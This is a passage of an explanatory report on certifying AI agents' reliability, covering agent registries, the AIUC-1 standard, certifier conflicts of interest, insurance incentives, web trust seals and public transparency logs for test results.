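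A provider's record could include results that passed at first but clients later rejected or had to repair. These cases would reveal faults that no test covered, but they can come to light very late. The law firm might not discover its mistake until the court asked for a file that the program had deleted.

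## Certificates and curated registries

An institution could have experts review an agent's work once, on behalf of thousands of clients. It could then issue a certificate, a signed statement that the agent meets published requirements, or describe the agent in a curated registry, whose operator examines the agents it lists. But existing schemes mostly cover security and company procedures, and the agent's provider often pays the examiner.

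### What two current schemes examine

In April 2026, the security company SecureAuth opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public. According to SecureAuth (2026), the registry evaluates widely used business agents against a single security framework. For each agent, it provides a trust score, information about identity and governance, and advice on safe use. The announcement doesn't mention how often an agent does its work correctly.

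The registry is free to use, but it runs on software that SecureAuth sells for controlling agents. SecureAuth therefore has little reason to make agents look safer than they are, and it may gain if they look risky.

In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects evidence about the provider's safeguards. Schellman (2026) was the first auditor AIUC authorised. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI systems run about 5,000 tests on an agent and analyse the results, then people make the final check.

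| | SecureAuth's registry | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Identity, security and governance | Data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society |
| Examiner | SecureAuth | AIUC and an outside auditor |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | Tests every quarter, audits every year |
| Who pays | SecureAuth | The provider |
| Task reliability | Not mentioned | Some tests, but no minimum success rate |

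The July 2026 version of AIUC-1, reproduced in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, has 51 requirements, four of them on reliability. The provider must have safeguards against false statements and unauthorised tool use, and outside experts must test for both at least every three months. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' unofficial copy of one requirement, lists the expected evidence as a report on the method, the findings and any fixes.

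A test for false statements could catch a summary that names the wrong party, if the testers used contracts like the client's. A provider can also list this error among its agent's main risks, in which case outside experts must test for it too. But none of the 51 requirements sets a pass mark. A summariser that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 55% of the time could both meet them, although AIUC reviews the results and might refuse the weaker one. A client would need the test report as well as the certificate to tell the two apart.

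### How much evidence providers publish

A certifier can run its own tests, but a registry that relies on published evidence will find very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* surveyed the public information available by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. Only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just of its underlying model, though a case study in the same paper counts two. The Index found third-party testing for three agents, all developed by Anthropic or OpenAI, and no published internal safety results for 25.

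Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks. Certificates for company procedures were much more common; only five agents had no documented compliance standard. A certificate of this kind can show that a company controls access to its data, but not whether its agent can read a contract.

The Index would miss any test results that providers show to customers privately. It also left out specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis, so its figures don't directly describe contract summarisers.

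### The case for curation

Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues that if filters can't catch every harmful program, the alternative is to list the programs people can trust. One of his examples is ClawHub, where malicious skills got past the scanners. Riley heads the Data Transfer Initiative, whose Data Trust Registry checks who is behind a piece of software, how it protects personal data and what it tells users. He wants such checks to deal with the obvious risks so that agents can succeed or fail on their capabilities.

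Curation also makes punishment more effective. In the earlier example, an honest provider's identity was worth $100, but cheating paid if it brought in more than $46, because the provider could return under a new name. If a registry identifies the company behind the agent and excludes it permanently, and the company has no other source of clients, cheating pays only if it brings in more than $100. This requires no deposit from honest providers.

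A registry can also act on behalf of all its clients by requiring each provider to sign a contract that makes the provider liable for certain losses. The registry can afford to sue a provider whose errors affect thousands of clients.

Insurers can add a financial reason to judge agents accurately. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. The article also says insurers helped create safety tests for electrical appliances. These precedents show that private testing can work when the tester bears some of the cost of accidents. However, an agent can change more after testing than a car does, because its provider can replace the model overnight.

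### What happened with web trust seals

Earlier certificates for websites show how curation can go wrong. TRUSTe issued a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2006), in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, compared TRUSTe's list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked websites automatically. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites from an internet provider's records, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

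Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust, so dubious sites are more likely to apply. A strict certifier would turn them away, but certifiers were paid only when they issued a certificate.

Suppose a market has 900 careful providers and 100 careless ones. Of these, 90 careful and 40 careless providers apply for a certificate, and the certifier approves every careful applicant. The value of the certificate then depends on how many careless applicants it rejects:

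| Careless applicants rejected | Careless share of certified providers | Careless share of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 7% |
| 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |

If the certifier rejects fewer than 75% of the careless applicants, clients would do better to choose a provider without a certificate.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, reporting that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may have improved the sites, but they don't show that the sites became better than uncertified ones. In the example above, rejecting 12% of applicants would still leave about 21% of certified providers careless, even if every rejected applicant were careless.

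A fairer objection is that TRUSTe certified how sites used personal information, while SiteAdvisor measured something broader, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still distribute unpleasant software. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general trustworthiness, and *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* reports that the difference persisted when he compared only complex commercial sites.

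Datamation reports that BBBOnline's seal, which involved a more laborious review, appeared to offer better assurance than TRUSTe's. Only 600 to 700 sites displayed it, compared with more than 2,400 for TRUSTe.

### Conflicts of interest in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 creates some of the same incentives. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser (2026) points out that the provider decides which agent to certify and chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a demanding one may lose customers. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them.

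A certified company can also be a business partner of its certifier. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification. In the same announcement, an AIUC co-founder praised Fieldguide's platform for supporting AIUC-1 audits. Fieldguide may fully deserve its certificate, but AIUC would have found it awkward to refuse.

A more independent body could reduce these conflicts. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AICPA governs SOC 2, a common type of report on companies' security controls. Its involvement would help most if AICPA, rather than AIUC, decided who could audit agents. But providers choose their auditors under SOC 2 too, and Zeltser writes that promises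 of "fast and easy" reports have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

### Whether insurance corrects the incentives

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, because AIUC sells the insurance. This argument is strongest when the insurer pays for the mistakes clients care about. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (February 2026) announced a policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents that can cover mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information. The insurer therefore has a direct interest in how often the agents are wrong.

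The price of insuring an agent could be evidence of its reliability. Suppose two agents each write 10,000 contract summaries a year, and one in every 200 wrong summaries leads to a $5,000 claim.

| Agent's success rate | Wrong summaries | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 800 | $20,000 |
| 55% | 4,500 | $112,500 |

An insurer that charged both providers $25,000 would expect to lose $87,500 a year on the weaker one, so it has good reason to test both agents and charge the weaker one more. If the prices were public, clients could compare them.

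Insurance is less effective against mistakes that nobody notices, since these lead to no claims. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding certain errors or capping what it pays, without making its tests more accurate. The strength of AIUC's incentive also depends on who bears the losses. According to its announcement, "leading insurers" offer the coverage. If these insurers pay most of the claims and AIUC earns fees for certification, AIUC has less to lose from a bad judgement.

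The tests have limits too. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Even a perfect score would mainly show that an agent rarely fails in difficult situations like those tested, not how often it misunderstands an ordinary request.

An insurer could also face many claims at once. Almost all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one faulty update could affect many insured companies. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few certifiers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

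### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers depend on certificates of another kind. When someone visits a bank's website, a certificate authority's signature shows that the site holds a key belonging to the bank's domain. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and it was in use for weeks before it became public. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates easier to discover:

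1. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it.
3. Major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises.
4. Domain owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.
5. If an owner finds one, the authority can revoke it. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that repeatedly makes mistakes.

A log's operator can't secretly remove an entry. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers every entry. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies only about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

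This works because Google knows which certificates it requested and can easily recognise a false one. Judgements of quality are harder to check. A log entry such as "91 of 100 summaries correct" doesn't show whether the tester marked the summaries properly. To find out, someone has to repeat the test or examine the work.

Publication could still prevent a provider from hiding bad results. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its provider commissions five tests of 100 contracts each. The best result will be about 85% on average, and the provider could advertise only that result. If testers had to register each test in a public log before it began, clients would see all five results, or notice that one was missing. A directory could enforce this by ignoring results from unregistered tests, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

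A public log would also let researchers assess the certifiers. Edelman could compare TRUSTe with SiteAdvisor because both had rated the same sites. A similar study of agents would need a list of certified agents and a record of later failures. AIUC recommends that financial institutions classify AI incidents and near misses in a common way, which would make such records easier to compare.

### Incumbents, lock-in and re-testing

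Certification costs take the largest share of revenue from small providers. If a certificate cost $30,000 a year, a provider that sold 100,000 summaries at $2 each would spend 15% of its revenue on it. One with ten times the sales would spend 1.5%. A new provider with an excellent agent might be unable to afford the certificate it needs to enter the registry, because it doesn't yet have the customers that being listed is supposed to bring.

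A dominant registry also gains power over the providers already in it. It could raise its fees, favour its own products or remove a competitor. Providers would depend on it less if they could take their signed test results to other registries, but those registries would have to accept the results.

Re-testing is also difficult because agents change often. Suppose a summariser handles 500 contracts a month and its success rate falls from 92% to 55% the day after a quarterly test. It could produce 675 wrong summaries before the next test, compared with 120 at the old rate.

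AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after important changes, including changes to its model, instructions, tools or data, and prefers to repeat only the affected tests. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the change. AIUC-1 requires providers to decide which changes need approval and to test those changes themselves. A registry could add a small independent check by sending the agent 20 contracts with known answers after every declared update and at random times in between. A weak agent would almost always get fewer than 17 right. If an agent scored below 17, the registry could suspend its certificate until the registry had repeated the full test.

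### Official work on agent standards

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, citing a lack of confidence in agents' reliability as one reason. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity as the initiative's three areas. None of these specifically includes a way to measure task success, but the law firm Pillsbury describes the initiative's scope as including methods for assessing agents' performance.

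The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, addressed performance more directly in a June 2026 consultation report. According to AIUC, the report recommends testing and continuous monitoring of AI systems in financial institutions. It also calls for institutions to examine both whether an agent reached its goal and whether it acted appropriately.

In its response, AIUC proposed that people independent of the system's developers and operators review performance tests for high-risk uses. It also asked the Board to state that a provider's certificate does not show that an agent is properly set up in a particular bank. AIUC discloses that it profits from outside assurance, and this advice is more persuasive because it limits what AIUC can claim for its own certificates. A bank that followed it could use certificates to narrow its choice of agents,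 but would still test the chosen agent with the bank's own documents, tools and limits.
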